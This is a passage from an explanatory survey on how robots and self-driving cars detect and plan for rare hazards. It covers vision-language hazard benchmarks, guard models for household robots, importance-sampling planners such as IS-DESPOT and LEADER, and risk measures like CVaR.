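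The training method, PR-Reasoner, teaches a model to describe the scene, identify the precursor, infer the hazard, suggest a response and issue a command such as "slow down and keep lane". The model receives five images covering two seconds, all taken before the hazard is visible. Liu and colleagues trained seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on about 78 scenarios, 15% of the total. Another AI model graded the answers on a four-level scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the two largest models.

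| What the score measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the scene | 0.349 | 0.483 |
| Identifying the hidden hazard | 0.359 | 0.389 |
| Avoiding unsupported risk claims | 0.043 | 0.261 |
| Choosing a suitable action | 0.595 | 0.807 |

FalseRisk penalises a model for inventing road users, behaviour or hazards that the scene does not support. Despite the name, higher scores are better. Six of the seven models improved on this measure, but the best score was 0.261, between "completely incorrect" (0) and "weakly correct" (0.33).

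The models improved most at choosing an action. This model's gain in identifying the hidden hazard was well within the margin of error, so it seems to have learned when to slow down better than why. In a sample of its low-scoring answers, 80.6% gave an object the wrong position or action, or confused one object with another.

Every scenario in PotentialRiskQA leads to a hazard, so the test cannot measure how often a model would slow down for ordinary braking, and FalseRisk is not a false-alarm rate. A test that included thousands of cases where brake lights come on and no hazard follows would be more informative about daily driving. The grader is also from the same Qwen family as some of the models, which might have affected their scores.

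The models' response time is another obstacle. The trained Qwen model took 2.35 seconds to answer on a data-centre chip, but the median time before the hazard became visible was only 1.63 seconds. A smaller model took 1.49 seconds. As with the slow hazard checks in the previous section, the car would need to slow down before the answer arrived.

### Hazards without labels

A car may also detect the early signs of a hazard but have no category for it. The Challenge Of Out-Of-Label, or COOOL, tests this with about 200 dashcam videos of unexpected hazards such as deer, debris and smoke. Many hazards are less than 50 pixels wide and high. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision and Language* that the labels mark when something becomes visible and when it becomes dangerous. For example, a dog being walked on the pavement is visible before it runs into the road and becomes a danger.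 Researchers can use the time between the two labels to measure how early a system raises an alarm.

Greer and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Their software compares each video frame with descriptions such as "hazard on the road" and "normal driving scene", and reports a hazard when the difference between the scores is large enough. It does not have to recognise the object, but it also does not locate it, so the planner receives a warning without information about where to steer.

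Because the COOOL videos contain many hazards, the researchers added footage of ordinary driving until about half the frames had a hazard. They set the alarm thresholds using the labelled hazard videos. Real roads have far fewer hazards and many scenes unlike those videos, so the same thresholds could produce mostly false alarms.

In a separate experiment, a program that plans a car's path received CLIP-style summaries of whole scenes, but its paths did not become more accurate. Passenger instructions that referred to things in the scene worked better and prevented some rare but severe planning failures. Recognising that a scene is dangerous evidently helps a planner only if the information is specific enough to change the path it plans.

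### Recorded drives and simulated ones

Liu and colleagues also tested whether PR-Reasoner helps with planning. On NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, a small planner scored 71.09 using the trained model's internal data and 67.13 using the untrained model's. The planner improved on both safety and progress, so it was not just driving more slowly.

This was an open-loop test, so the planner's decisions did not affect its later input. The score therefore does not show whether the car would have avoided a hidden child. If the planner moves over for a better view, the recording does not show that view, and other road users do not react to the move. Small mistakes also cannot build up. Since a child rarely emerges in a recorded drive, a planner that ignores every gap can match the human driver's path very well.

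*OnCue* (2026) used closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next, to examine how planners cope with hidden road users. One planner, PDM-Closed, proposes several paths and scores each before choosing one. *OnCue* changed the scoring so that more sideways contacts counted as the car's fault. When the other road user was hidden, collisions fell from 29.8% to 18.4% in tests labelled "Reactive", but only from 75.8% to 73.0% in those labelled "Anticipatory". Choosing a better evasive path probably helps little if the car should have slowed down before it saw anyone.

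*OnCue* also controls for planners that seem safe because they are slow. It compares a simple driving model that slows near parked vehicles and crossing lanes with one that is slow everywhere. The researchers set the second model's speed so that both typically covered the same distance in four seconds when no hidden road user appeared. Any difference in collisions should then come mainly from where the car slows down. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) similarly measures both collisions and the time taken to pass, with simulated pedestrians who hesitate, turn back or rush out from behind an obstacle.

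Closed-loop results depend heavily on how the simulated people behave. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports collisions in 23.3% of 2,000 runs with the CARLA driving simulator's standard pedestrians, and in 7.5% of 10,000 runs with a model designed to behave more like real pedestrians. Even the lower rate is higher than in real traffic. Collision rates from these simulators are therefore more useful for comparing planners tested with the same simulated pedestrians than for predicting how many people a car will hit.

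## Recognising household hazards with vision-language models

Danger in a home often depends on what things are and what people do with them, whereas a driverless car can judge most dangers from positions and speeds. A pan on a hob becomes dangerous when its handle sticks out where a toddler can grab it, and bleach that is fine under the sink is a hazard next to food. Vision-language models are a natural choice for recognising such combinations because they learn from huge collections of text and pictures that cover the objects and people involved.

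A home robot's own actions also create many hazards. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a power strip below a houseplant, which is harmless until the robot waters the plant.

Suppose a robot asked to fry an egg puts the pan on the hob with the handle pointing outward, lights the burner and turns to the fridge, and a toddler walks in. To prevent a burn, the robot has to notice the handle without being told, judge that avoiding a burn matters more than finishing breakfast on time, interrupt the cooking, and choose the right corrective steps and their order. Researchers have tested all four skills, mostly in simulated homes.

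### Noticing what nobody mentioned

In *HomeSafeBench*, Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025) put models in simulated rooms with one to five hazards and gave them 20 steps to walk around, look and report any hazards. The 1,000 tasks contained 3,000 hazards, such as a kitchen knife on a TV stand within a child's reach. A person who tried 50 of the tasks scored 98% on F1, a measure that combines the share of hazards found with the share of reports that were correct. In the paper's 2026 update, the best commercial model, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 34.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 30.8%. GPT-5.5 missed 69% of all hazards and 85% of those involving child safety, and 70% of its reports were wrong.

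Yao and colleagues mainly blame poor recognition of hazards, but the models also explored badly. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, and its score fell by only 2.4 points when the researchers stopped it from walking. In the egg example, the robot is facing the fridge when the toddler arrives, so it has to look back at the hob or remember how it left the pan.

Models also overlook objects that are in view. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng et al., 2026) tested 11 models in simulated kitchens with six kinds of hazard, such as a phone lying in the sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. When asked about hazards directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 52.5% from images alone and 92.5% when it also received an accurate written description of the objects in view. The model could evidently identify the dangers once the objects were described, but often failed to make out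 the objects in the images.

Choi and colleagues found that vision-language models tend to report visually obvious risks, such as fire and sharp objects, and to overlook contamination, chemical exposure and crushing. A robot using one of these models may therefore be more likely to notice a lit burner than bleach beside a salad.

The same models raise many false alarms when asked about a single scene. Nearly all the models in SafetyALFRED reported a hazard in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had not placed one. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 83.3% of harmless cases risky. A direct question about danger may lower a model's threshold for reporting a hazard, while a room search limited to a few steps leaves many hazards unexamined. Engineers therefore can't assume a model that is overcautious in one test will be cautious in another.

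Model rankings may also change from one benchmark to another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on four safety benchmarks, none specific to household robots, and found no evidence that the rankings agreed.

### Judging how bad it could be

If the robot notices that the milk is out of the fridge while the egg fries, it needs some idea of severity to deal with the pan first. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HomeSafe-Bench*, a different benchmark despite the similar name, using 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of robots doing something dangerous at home. They graded each hazard's severity on a four-level scale, following US injury-reporting guidelines, and asked models to do the same.

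The models, especially the smaller ones, usually overestimated severity, but some mid-sized models often underestimated it. InternVL3.5-8B had the best overall score for timely warnings and the best severity estimates.

Underestimating a hazard's severity can stop the robot from acting at all. Suppose the delay from turning the handle inward has a penalty of 1 and a burn has a penalty of 5,000. By the threshold formula from the first section, the robot should turn the handle if the chance of a burn exceeds 1 in 5,001. If the model mistakes the burn for a minor injury with a penalty of 50, the robot will wait until the chance exceeds 1 in 51. Overestimating every hazard is also a problem, because the robot will then treat the milk as urgently as the pan.

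Benchmark averages can hide how well a model recognises severe hazards. SafetyALFRED's overall score weights its six kinds of hazard equally, so spoiled food counts as much as a fire.

### Interrupting the task

Sometimes the instruction itself is dangerous and the robot should refuse it. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine designs of robot-planning software on 450 hazardous and 300 safe tasks in simulated homes. The designs used GPT-4 as the underlying model, and the prompt did not mention safety. The most cautious design refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous instructions, such as "Break the Vase".

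Wording made a large difference to refusal rates. In a separate set of tasks with four levels of abstraction, the same design refused 19% of the most concrete instructions and 48% of the most abstract. The model has to infer the danger from a concrete instruction such as "Placing eggs in the microwave and turning it on", while an abstract instruction to cause an explosion hazard states it explicitly.

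Most chores start with a harmless instruction, but the robot has to break off if it meets a hazard. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested whether models would do this by giving them a chore, the correct actions so far and the current view, then asking for the next action. The prompt told the models to deal with hazards and included an example. The table compares the hazards the models identified when asked directly with those they acted on during a chore. The paper's "Gemini 1.5-ER" is apparently Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots.

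| Model | Identified, images only | Acted on, images only | Identified, with description | Acted on, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 33.1% | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 1.5-ER | 41.5% | 20.4% | 77.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.1% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 19.7% |

With the description, Qwen3-VL-32B chose the expected action 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard, so poor planning in general does not explain the gap. When the models chose the wrong action in the presence of a hazard, they mostly carried on with the chore.

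The test is strict about timing, because a model fails if it deals with the hazard one step late, even when the delay would do no harm. It is easier in that the model never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes. The Gemini 2.5 Pro results come from only 100 examples. For falls and trips, the model identified 76.5% of hazards and acted on 11.8%, which probably means 13 and 2 out of 17.

Other researchers have found the same gap. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes AGENTSAFE, a benchmark with 45 scenarios and 1,350 hazardous tasks that scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many of the agents perceived hazards but did not plan around them. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks (2025) test models with questions about dangers in written scenarios, images and videos. A high score on these questions would not show that a robot would stop frying an egg to turn the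 handle.

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues suspect that the chore takes up attention that the model would otherwise give to hazards. To test this, they had a separate copy of each model look for hazards and pass its findings to the copy that was planning. Qwen3-VL-32B's success with misused appliances rose from 0.7% to 71.1%, and its overall success rose from 19.7% to 32.5%. But its success with fire hazards fell from 71.2% to 43.7%, so adding a separate hazard check can also make a planner worse at dealing with hazards it already handled well.

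### The right remedy in the right order

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks safety during a chore as well as at the end, because a robot that deals with a hazard too late may still leave a kitchen that looks safe. For example, a robot fails if it puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate. The benchmark has 161 scenarios with 388 risks, and the models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

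GPT-4o met 81.5% of the safety conditions that applied after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 16.7% of those that applied beforehand, such as moving an oil bottle away from a burner before lighting it. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out the later steps from its list of past actions, but has to examine the scene to take precautions. If so, the robot frying an egg would be more likely to turn off the burner afterwards than to turn the handle inward before lighting it. IS-Bench cannot test what happens when the toddler walks in, because only the robot's actions change anything in its simulation.

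Choosing the right remedy also depends on identifying the hazard correctly. Choi and colleagues gave planning models descriptions of hazards, some of them wrong, and compared each model's next action with the remedy people had chosen. The two matched 90.4% of the time when the description had both the hazard and the type of risk right, 58.6% when the hazard was wrong, and 28.4% when both were wrong. Some of this difference may arise because confusing scenes are harder both to diagnose and to fix.

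In one example, a model labels an overhanging pan handle a fire risk, so the response addresses the wrong danger. A robot that made this mistake while frying an egg might turn off the burner but leave the hot pan within a toddler's reach. It should turn the handle inward, then turn off the burner, and only then fetch an adult, because fetching the adult first would leave the toddler alone with the pan.

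### Safer robots that finish less

The simplest way to make a model more careful is to change its prompt. Lu and colleagues compared prompts that gave a general reminder to consider hazards, told the model to list the risks before planning, or stated the exact safety conditions for the task.

| Prompt | GPT-4o: finished | GPT-4o: finished safely | Gemini 2.5 Pro: finished | Gemini 2.5 Pro: finished safely |
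|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| List the risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| Exact safety conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 66.3% | 58.8% |

Averaged across all models, listing the risks raised the share of safety conditions met by 9.3 percentage points and lowered the share of tasks finished by 9.4. GPT-4o finished fewer tasks unsafely, down from 47.5% to 20%, but it left more undone and finished no more safely than before. That is an improvement if an unfinished chore is harmless, but a robot that stops halfway through frying an egg may leave the burner on. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points in safe completion and lost about four in overall completion, so how much completion falls when models are asked to take more care varies a great deal between them.

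When the prompt stated the exact conditions, GPT-4o met 91.2% of them. Lu and colleagues conclude that models' main weakness is spotting risks, and that they are fairly good at avoiding the ones they know about. This seems to contradict SafetyALFRED, in which models identified hazards and then ignored them. The two results are compatible if models know about many hazards but don't use that knowledge during a chore unless a direct question or an explicit condition prompts them to.

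### Guard models

A guard model supplies that cue by checking the planner's work. EMBGuard, which Choi and colleagues developed, works in four steps:

1. The planner proposes an action in words, such as "light the burner".
2. The guard receives the proposal together with a camera image of the scene.
3. It decides whether the action would be risky there. If so, it picks one of seven types of risk and describes the hazard.
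4. The planner uses that description to choose a different action.

Choi and colleagues trained EMBGuard on 15,100 pairs, each with an AI-generated image and an action. Some pairs show a hazard that the action would not trigger, such as a plant near a power strip when the action is to move the strip rather than water the plant. The model therefore cannot succeed by flagging every power strip. The larger version, EMBGuard-4B, takes about 0.7 seconds per check on a workstation graphics card.

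EMBGuard-4B correctly judged whether an action was risky in 54.3% of 329 test cases with real photographs. GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4%. None of the three did much better than a guard that always answered "risky", which would have scored 54.4% because 179 of the cases were risky. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the cases.

The researchers also tested guards on individual steps from 59 IS-Bench tasks. The table shows how many risky steps each guard caught and how many safe steps it wrongly stopped. The 71% for EMBGuard-4B was calculated from its other published rates.

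| Guard | Risky steps caught | Safe steps stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64% | 29% |
| EMBGuard-4B | about 71% | 39% |

EMBGuard-4B does nearly as well as a general model eight times its size, which matters for a robot with a small computer. But in a chore with ten safe steps, it would stop the robot needlessly about four times. It described the hazard correctly in only about 23% of the risky steps it caught, so the planner would often receive a wrong description.

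A guard that checks proposed actions may also miss an action that the planner leaves out, such as turning off the burner. Choi and colleagues did not test such omissions, because they used only the precautions that come before a risky step, which make up about a quarter of IS-Bench's risks. Yin and colleagues tried a similar filter, in which GPT-4 checked each planned step and stopped the plan if the step looked unsafe. It blocked some hazardous instructions but also blocked many safe ones. It barely helped with long tasks that required the robot to do something like turn off a burner soon after lighting it.

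Pu and colleagues' HD-Guard monitors video of the robot instead of checking its proposed actions. A small model labels each frame green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot immediately. A yellow label raises the sampling rate from one frame per second to five and sends recent frames to a larger model, which predicts what is likely to happen next. Meanwhile, the small model keeps labelling frames and can still stop the robot.

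Timing is difficult for all such monitors. Claude Opus 4.1 reported a hazard in 93.6% of the HomeSafe-Bench videos, but in 66.9% of them its warning came before the robot had started to do anything dangerous. HD-Guard warned too early in 24.9% of the videos and gave no warning before the accident in 32.2%. The best-scoring single model, InternVL3.5-8B, warned too early in 53.9% and too late or never in 8.7%. HD-Guard takes 3.1 seconds on average to respond, which is longer than a toddler may need to pull down a pan.

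### Written rules

Designers can also give a robot written rules, which Google DeepMind researchers call a constitution in the 2025 paper that introduced ASIMOV. A rule such as "be careful with hot things" has the same weakness as a general reminder, since the model still has to notice that it applies. IS-Bench contains a more precise kind of rule, which Lu and colleagues use for scoring but which could also control a robot:

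1. Start with a principle, such as turning a burner off after use.
2. Attach a trigger, in this case the robot turning on the stove.
3. Express the goal as a condition that software can check: the stove is not on.
4. Once the trigger has occurred, don't let the robot mark the chore as finished until the condition is true.

A rule like this catches the forgotten burner without relying on the model's judgment, if the robot can sense whether the stove is on. It never makes the robot refuse a safe action, although a faulty sensor could keep the robot from finishing. Such rules suit hazards that the robot creates itself, because its own actions are reliable triggers. In the egg example, the rule "Before lighting a burner, turn the pan handle inward" would have prevented the danger before the toddler arrived.

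Rules are less useful for hazards that people create. If a resident leaves bleach beside the salad, none of the robot's own actions would trigger a check, so the robot has to notice the bleach itself. Even stating a rule in the prompt does not guarantee compliance. In SafeAgentBench's long tasks, which included an explicit safety requirement, the best of the nine designs finished 70% of tasks safely and 11% unsafely, and left the rest incomplete.

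### Tests full of hazards

Hazards are far more common in these benchmarks than in a real kitchen. IS-Bench averages 2.4 risks per scenario, and 60% of SafeAgentBench's tasks are hazardous. Every HomeSafeBench task and every HomeSafe-Bench video contains at least one hazard, so a model that reported danger in every HomeSafe-Bench video would have a perfect detection rate.

The error rates in the guard table imply that about one step in six was risky. At that prevalence, 22% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's alarms were correct. Suppose instead that a home robot meets one risky step in 1,000 ten-step chores. With the same error rates, Gemini would stop the robot needlessly about 5,700 times, and about 1 alarm in 6,500 would be real. GPT-5.1 would do slightly better, at about 1 in 4,500, but the owner would probably switch off either guard within a day.

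Newer models may have much lower error rates, but benchmarks this dense with hazards can hardly show whether those rates are low enough. For half of its alarms to be correct at that prevalence, a guard that caught every risky step could stop only about one safe step in 10,000. The 59 short tasks contain far too few safe steps to measure such a rate. The benchmarks also leave out many of the events that matter most here. Lu and colleagues excluded risks from IS-Bench that were exceedingly rare or difficult to simulate.

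## Planning for unlikely disasters

Once a robot has recognised that a toddler might grab a pan handle or that a child might be behind a van, its planner has to decide how to respond. To do this, it needs a way to choose which possible futures to examine and a rule for how much weight to give the bad ones. A robot that gets either wrong may carry on when it should have slowed down, but the two mistakes need different remedies.

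Suppose a car can either drive on or slow down. Driving on has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash with a loss of 1,000 and otherwise loses nothing, so its expected loss is 1. Slowing down always loses 0.5, so the car should slow down.

### When the sample contains no disaster

If a crash has a 0.1% probability and the planner samples 100 futures according to their true probabilities, there is a 0.999¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 90%, that none of them includes a crash. The planner then estimates that driving on has no expected loss, and continues. If the sample does include a crash, the planner estimates its probability at 1% or more, at least ten times the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but no single sample of 100 can produce an estimate of 0.1%.

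*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the typical error in estimating an event's probability p from m samples as about 1/√(mp) of p. Reducing the error to 10% for a crash with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would take 100,000 samples.

Importance sampling, which the first section introduced, needs far fewer. Write p(x) for the probability of a future x and f(x) for its loss. The expected loss is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all futures, and multiplying and dividing by another probability q(x) leaves it unchanged:

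Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is also an average, but over futures that occur with probability q. The planner can therefore draw futures from q, multiply each loss by the weight p/q, and take the mean. This works as long as q is nonzero for every future that contributes to the sum.

Suppose a crash has a probability of 0.001, but the planner samples it 20% of the time. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, and every other future gets a weight of about 1.25. A sample of 100 futures contains about 20 crashes, so the estimated probability averages 20 × 0.005/100 = 0.001, the same as with ordinary sampling. The typical error is 0.0002, which ordinary sampling would need about 25,000 futures to match.

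Some choices of q are better than others. If μ is the expected loss, the variance of an estimate from n draws is

(1/n) × [Σ p(x)² f(x)² / q(x) − μ²]

Only the sum depends on q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can't be smaller than the square of Σ p(x)|f(x)|, and it reaches that minimum when

q(x) ∝ p(x) |f(x)|

The planner should therefore draw each future in proportion to its probability times its loss. The rule in the first section used distance from the average instead, because that rule was for the version of importance sampling that divides by the sum of the weights. In this example only the crash has a loss, so the planner would draw only the crash. One draw with a weight of 0.001 would give exactly the right answer. If every other future had a loss of 2 from delay, the crash would get about a third of the draws.

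The best choice of the sampling distribution q depends on losses the planner has not yet simulated, so in practice q is a guess. A bad guess can make the estimate worse than sampling events at the rates they actually occur. If a planner concentrates on swerving cars and draws running children a tenth as often as they occur, most of its samples will contain no child, and any child it does draw will be given ten times the weight.

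### Why people might dwell on disasters

Lieder and colleagues think the human mind does something similar. They consider a person with time to imagine only a few outcomes of a choice. The person's estimate of the choice's average utility can be wrong because of bias or variance, but as the number of imagined outcomes grows, the squared bias shrinks much faster than the variance. They therefore look for the sampling rule with the least variance, which depends on how far each outcome's utility is from the average. Since the person doesn't know that average in advance, they replace it with the average from similar past decisions or, failing that, with zero. The result is utility-weighted sampling, in which an outcome o comes to mind in proportion to p(o)|u(o)|, its probability times the size of its utility.

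The clearest example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, where surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth −1,000,000,000. Someone who imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability would need to imagine 51 games to refuse at least 99.99% of the time. With utility-weighted sampling, one imagined game is enough, because its outcome is almost certainly death.

The decision is right, but it rests on a wrong estimate. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels the correction when every draw is the same, so one imagined death gives an estimate of −1,000,000,000, six times the correct expected loss. For the one-in-a-million disaster in the helmet example, the estimate would be a million times the correct loss. This may not matter for a yes-or-no decision, but a robot that passed the number on to another calculation would be treating the disaster as certain. Its designers should either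 draw enough futures for the correction to work or divide by the number of draws instead.

For a choice between two actions, Lieder and colleagues replace the size of the utility with the difference between the two actions' utilities. This version is probably more useful for robots, because a car deciding whether to slow down has no reason to simulate a bridge collapse that would destroy it at either speed.

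The theory predicts that people overestimate how often extreme events happen, as mentioned in the first section. To test this, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. Across 37 events, the rank correlation between how extreme an event seemed and how much people overestimated its frequency was 0.46. They overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 and slightly underestimated that of headaches. However, an earlier study found that people also overestimate causes of death that get more media coverage, so news reports could explain part of the effect.

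Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, object that minimising variance is only optimal when people imagine many outcomes. Their rule multiplies each outcome's share by

√(1 + 1/(d√s))

where d is the outcome's distance from the average and s is the number of outcomes the person has time to imagine. With two imagined outcomes, this increases the weight of an ordinary outcome (d = 1) by 31% and leaves a disaster's almost unchanged. With 100, the increase is only 5%, and the two theories converge as s grows. A person in a hurry should therefore still dwell on disasters, but a little less than Lieder and colleagues suggest.

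The newer model reproduces the well-known finding that people's appetite for risk reverses between gains and losses and between likely and unlikely outcomes. Lieder and colleagues had to assume noisy utilities to reproduce it well. The frequency experiment doesn't favor either theory, because both predict that people over-represent extreme events. The newer formula is awkward for a robot because multiplying every utility by ten changes how often the planner should draw each outcome, even though the units are arbitrary.

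### Sampling the dangerous scenarios

*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) adds importance sampling to DESPOT, the planner from the first section that searches only the histories in its sampled scenarios. The new version, IS-DESPOT, samples dangerous scenarios more often and uses the importance weights when it compares plans.

A puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors illustrates the problem of planning for unlikely disasters. The tiger is behind the right-hand door only 1% of the time, but opening that door when the tiger is there loses 10,000. Opening a door without the tiger earns 10. The player can also listen for the tiger, which costs 1 and gives the correct answer 85% of the time.

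IS-DESPOT came close to the best possible score with 32 scenarios, while the original planner did not with 500. Even 500 scenarios can be too few for a 1% danger because listening makes the danger rarer. After one report that the tiger is on the left, the chance that it is on the right falls to 0.18%, and 500 ordinary scenarios leave out that case 41% of the time. A planner that misses it will open the right-hand door, which at that point loses about 8 on average.

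The best sampling rule here differs slightly from p|f|, because the planner simulates what happens from each starting state and the results vary. Luo and colleagues show that a state's share should be proportional to

p × √(mean² + variance)

where the mean and variance are those of the total reward from that state. The tiger on the right gets 60% of the draws under this rule. Using the mean alone would give it only 13%, since most simulated games with the tiger there still ended well. A designer who looked only at average outcomes would therefore pay too little attention to states that are usually harmless and occasionally disastrous.

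The researchers found these shares by running 50,000 simulations in advance for each task and grouping the states by a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Setting the shares by hand was less reliable. In a version of Pac-Man with hidden ghosts, the planner scored 318 without importance sampling and 317 when the researchers raised the chance of being chased by the same amount at every distance. It scored 327 with learned shares, which raised the chance by different amounts at different distances. Importance sampling made little difference on a rock-collecting task with no rare disasters.

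Long plans are also difficult because the weights multiply at every step. If the planner exaggerated the danger throughout and each safe step had a weight of 1.25, a scenario with 20 safe steps would have a weight of about 87. The error bound that Luo and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight a scenario could have, so a planner should exaggerate the danger only where it needs to.

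They also tested IS-DESPOT on a single-seat vehicle driving at up to 1.2 m/s among pedestrians on a university plaza. This time they chose the dangers by hand, after studying near-collisions with the original planner:

- a pedestrian suddenly changing destination
- the vehicle failing to slow down several times in a row
- a distracted pedestrian walking straight into the vehicle

In one staged scene, a pedestrian walked towards a shop and then turned abruptly towards a garage, across the vehicle's path. The original planner had assigned a high probability to the pedestrian going to the shop, so it accelerated and then had to make an emergency stop. IS-DESPOT had assigned the same probability but still examined the garage route. It held its speed, then slowed to let the pedestrian pass.

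One staged scene is only an illustration, so the researchers also ran 15,000 simulated trials with each planner. IS-DESPOT's collision rate was a little over a quarter of the original planner's, with similar travel times. Raising the penalty for a collision hardly reduced the rate, which suggests that the planners' remaining mistakes had little to do with how heavily they weighted collisions. A larger penalty makes no difference when a planner's sample doesn't include the collision.

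### Learning where to pay attention

Choosing the dangers by hand becomes impractical in heavy traffic, where each of twenty nearby vehicles may have several possible routes. Danesh, Cai and Hsu (2022), in *LEADER*, trained a neural network to do it. Their system works like this:

1. It tracks a belief about which route each nearby road user intends to take.
2. A network called the attention generator turns that belief and the current observation into a second set of probabilities, which determine how often the planner samples each route.
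3. The planner, a version of IS-DESPOT, samples routes using the second set, corrects with the weights p/q, and decides whether to accelerate, hold its speed or slow down.
4. During training, a second network learns to predict how good the planner thinks its best plan is. The generator uses those predictions to find the attention that makes the planner's estimate as low as possible.

The generator and planner are therefore opponents in a game, with the planner choosing the best response to the hazards the generator produces. In one highway scene, a vehicle alongside the robot's car seemed likely to move right, away from it. The generator raised the probability of a move left, into the car's path, and the planner slowed the car down. Nobody had to label dangerous routes. Only the starting intentions come from the altered probabilities, so the weights don't multiply over the steps of a plan.

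Danesh and colleagues tested the trained system in 400 simulated runs in Addis Ababa's Meskel Square, on a Singapore highway and at a complicated roundabout in Swindon, England.

| Attention | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Learned (LEADER) | 0.007 | 115 |
| Equal for every route | 0.014 | 102 |
| More for routes with a shorter time to collision | 0.016 | 100 |

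LEADER halved the collision rate and also travelled farther, so it did not become safer just by driving slowly. The hand-written rule based on time to collision did no better than giving every route equal attention. The table does not include a planner that sampled routes at their natural frequencies, so it does not show how much equal attention had already helped.

These collision rates are still high. If each step lasted a third of a second, as in the planner's model, LEADER would crash about once every 13 hours. The simulated traffic was dense and unregulated, so it is hard to compare this rate with ordinary driving. The model also leaves out sensor noise and hidden road users. LEADER can only divide attention among road users it has already detected, so it would give none to a child hidden behind a van.

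### Why an opponent helps

An adversarial generator can affect the planner's estimates only because the planner has a limited number of samples. With unlimited samples, the weights would cancel the generator's bias, and no choice of attention could change the estimates.

With few samples, the planner's mistakes tend to be optimistic. It picks the plan that looks best, and a plan can look best because the sample missed its dangers. In the earlier example, a sample of 100 ordinary futures contains no crash 90% of the time, so the planner usually estimates that driving on will lose nothing. Averaged over many samples, the estimated loss of its chosen plan is about 0.05, although even the best plan actually loses 0.5.

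Now suppose a generator is designed to make that expectation as bad as possible. It raises the crash's share of the draws to 20%, which brings the planner's average expected loss to almost exactly 0.5, and the planner wrongly prefers driving on only about 0.2% of the time. Slowing down is always available at a loss of 0.5, so the generator can remove the planner's false optimism but can't push the expected loss any higher.

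A real planner may fall short of this ideal because its search time is limited. Danesh and colleagues describe LEADER's predictions as conservative, so some of the generator's bias may remain after the correction. Testing a version without the weights would show how much the correction matters. The generator could also waste attention on dangers that are equally bad whatever the car does, because it looks for low estimates rather than differences between plans.

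### How much should the bad futures count?

Even a planner that sampled every future would need a rule for comparing plans. Suppose slowing down now loses 2 instead of 0.5. Plan A is to drive on, and plan B is to slow down. The table compares them using four common measures, with a loss above 10 counting as failure.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 2 | A |
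| Chance of failure, with a limit of 1% | 0.1% | 0% | Both allowed |
| CVaR over the worst 1% | 100 | 2 | B |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 2 | B |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. For plan A, the worst 1% consists of the crash, which has a probability of 0.1% and a loss of 1,000, and ordinary driving, which makes up the other 0.9% and has no loss. Plan A's CVaR is therefore a tenth of 1,000, or 100.

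The case for using expected loss is strongest when a robot makes the same decision many times and the losses add up. Over a million passes, plan A would lose about a million and plan B two million. A designer who prefers B accepts 2,000 in delays to prevent each crash, despite rating a crash as a loss of only 1,000. If that trade seems worthwhile, the designer probably set the crash figure too low and should raise it.

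Expected loss can mislead a robot when the estimated probability is wrong. Plan A becomes the worse choice if the probability of a crash exceeds 0.2%, which is only twice the estimate, and estimates for rare hazards are often off by much more than a factor of two.

CVaR has a built-in margin for such errors. In their survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), Akella, Dixit and colleagues explain that CVaR and similar measures equal the highest expected loss over a set of probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 1%, the set includes every distribution that raises no probability by more than a factor of 100. Plan A scores 100 because the crash counts as though it had a probability of 10%. Importance sampling also exaggerates the crash's probability, but it corrects for this before the planner decides, whereas CVaR does not.

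The size of the margin is arbitrary, though. In this example, CVaR favours plan B for any tail smaller than 50%, so the car would slow down whether the designer chose 10% or 1%. A team with good data on tyre failures and poor data on running children would also apply the same margin to both. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) presents a planner that allows directly for errors in its model of how the world changes. On two benchmarks with a faulty model, this planner had far fewer catastrophic failures than an ordinary sampling planner and scored higher.

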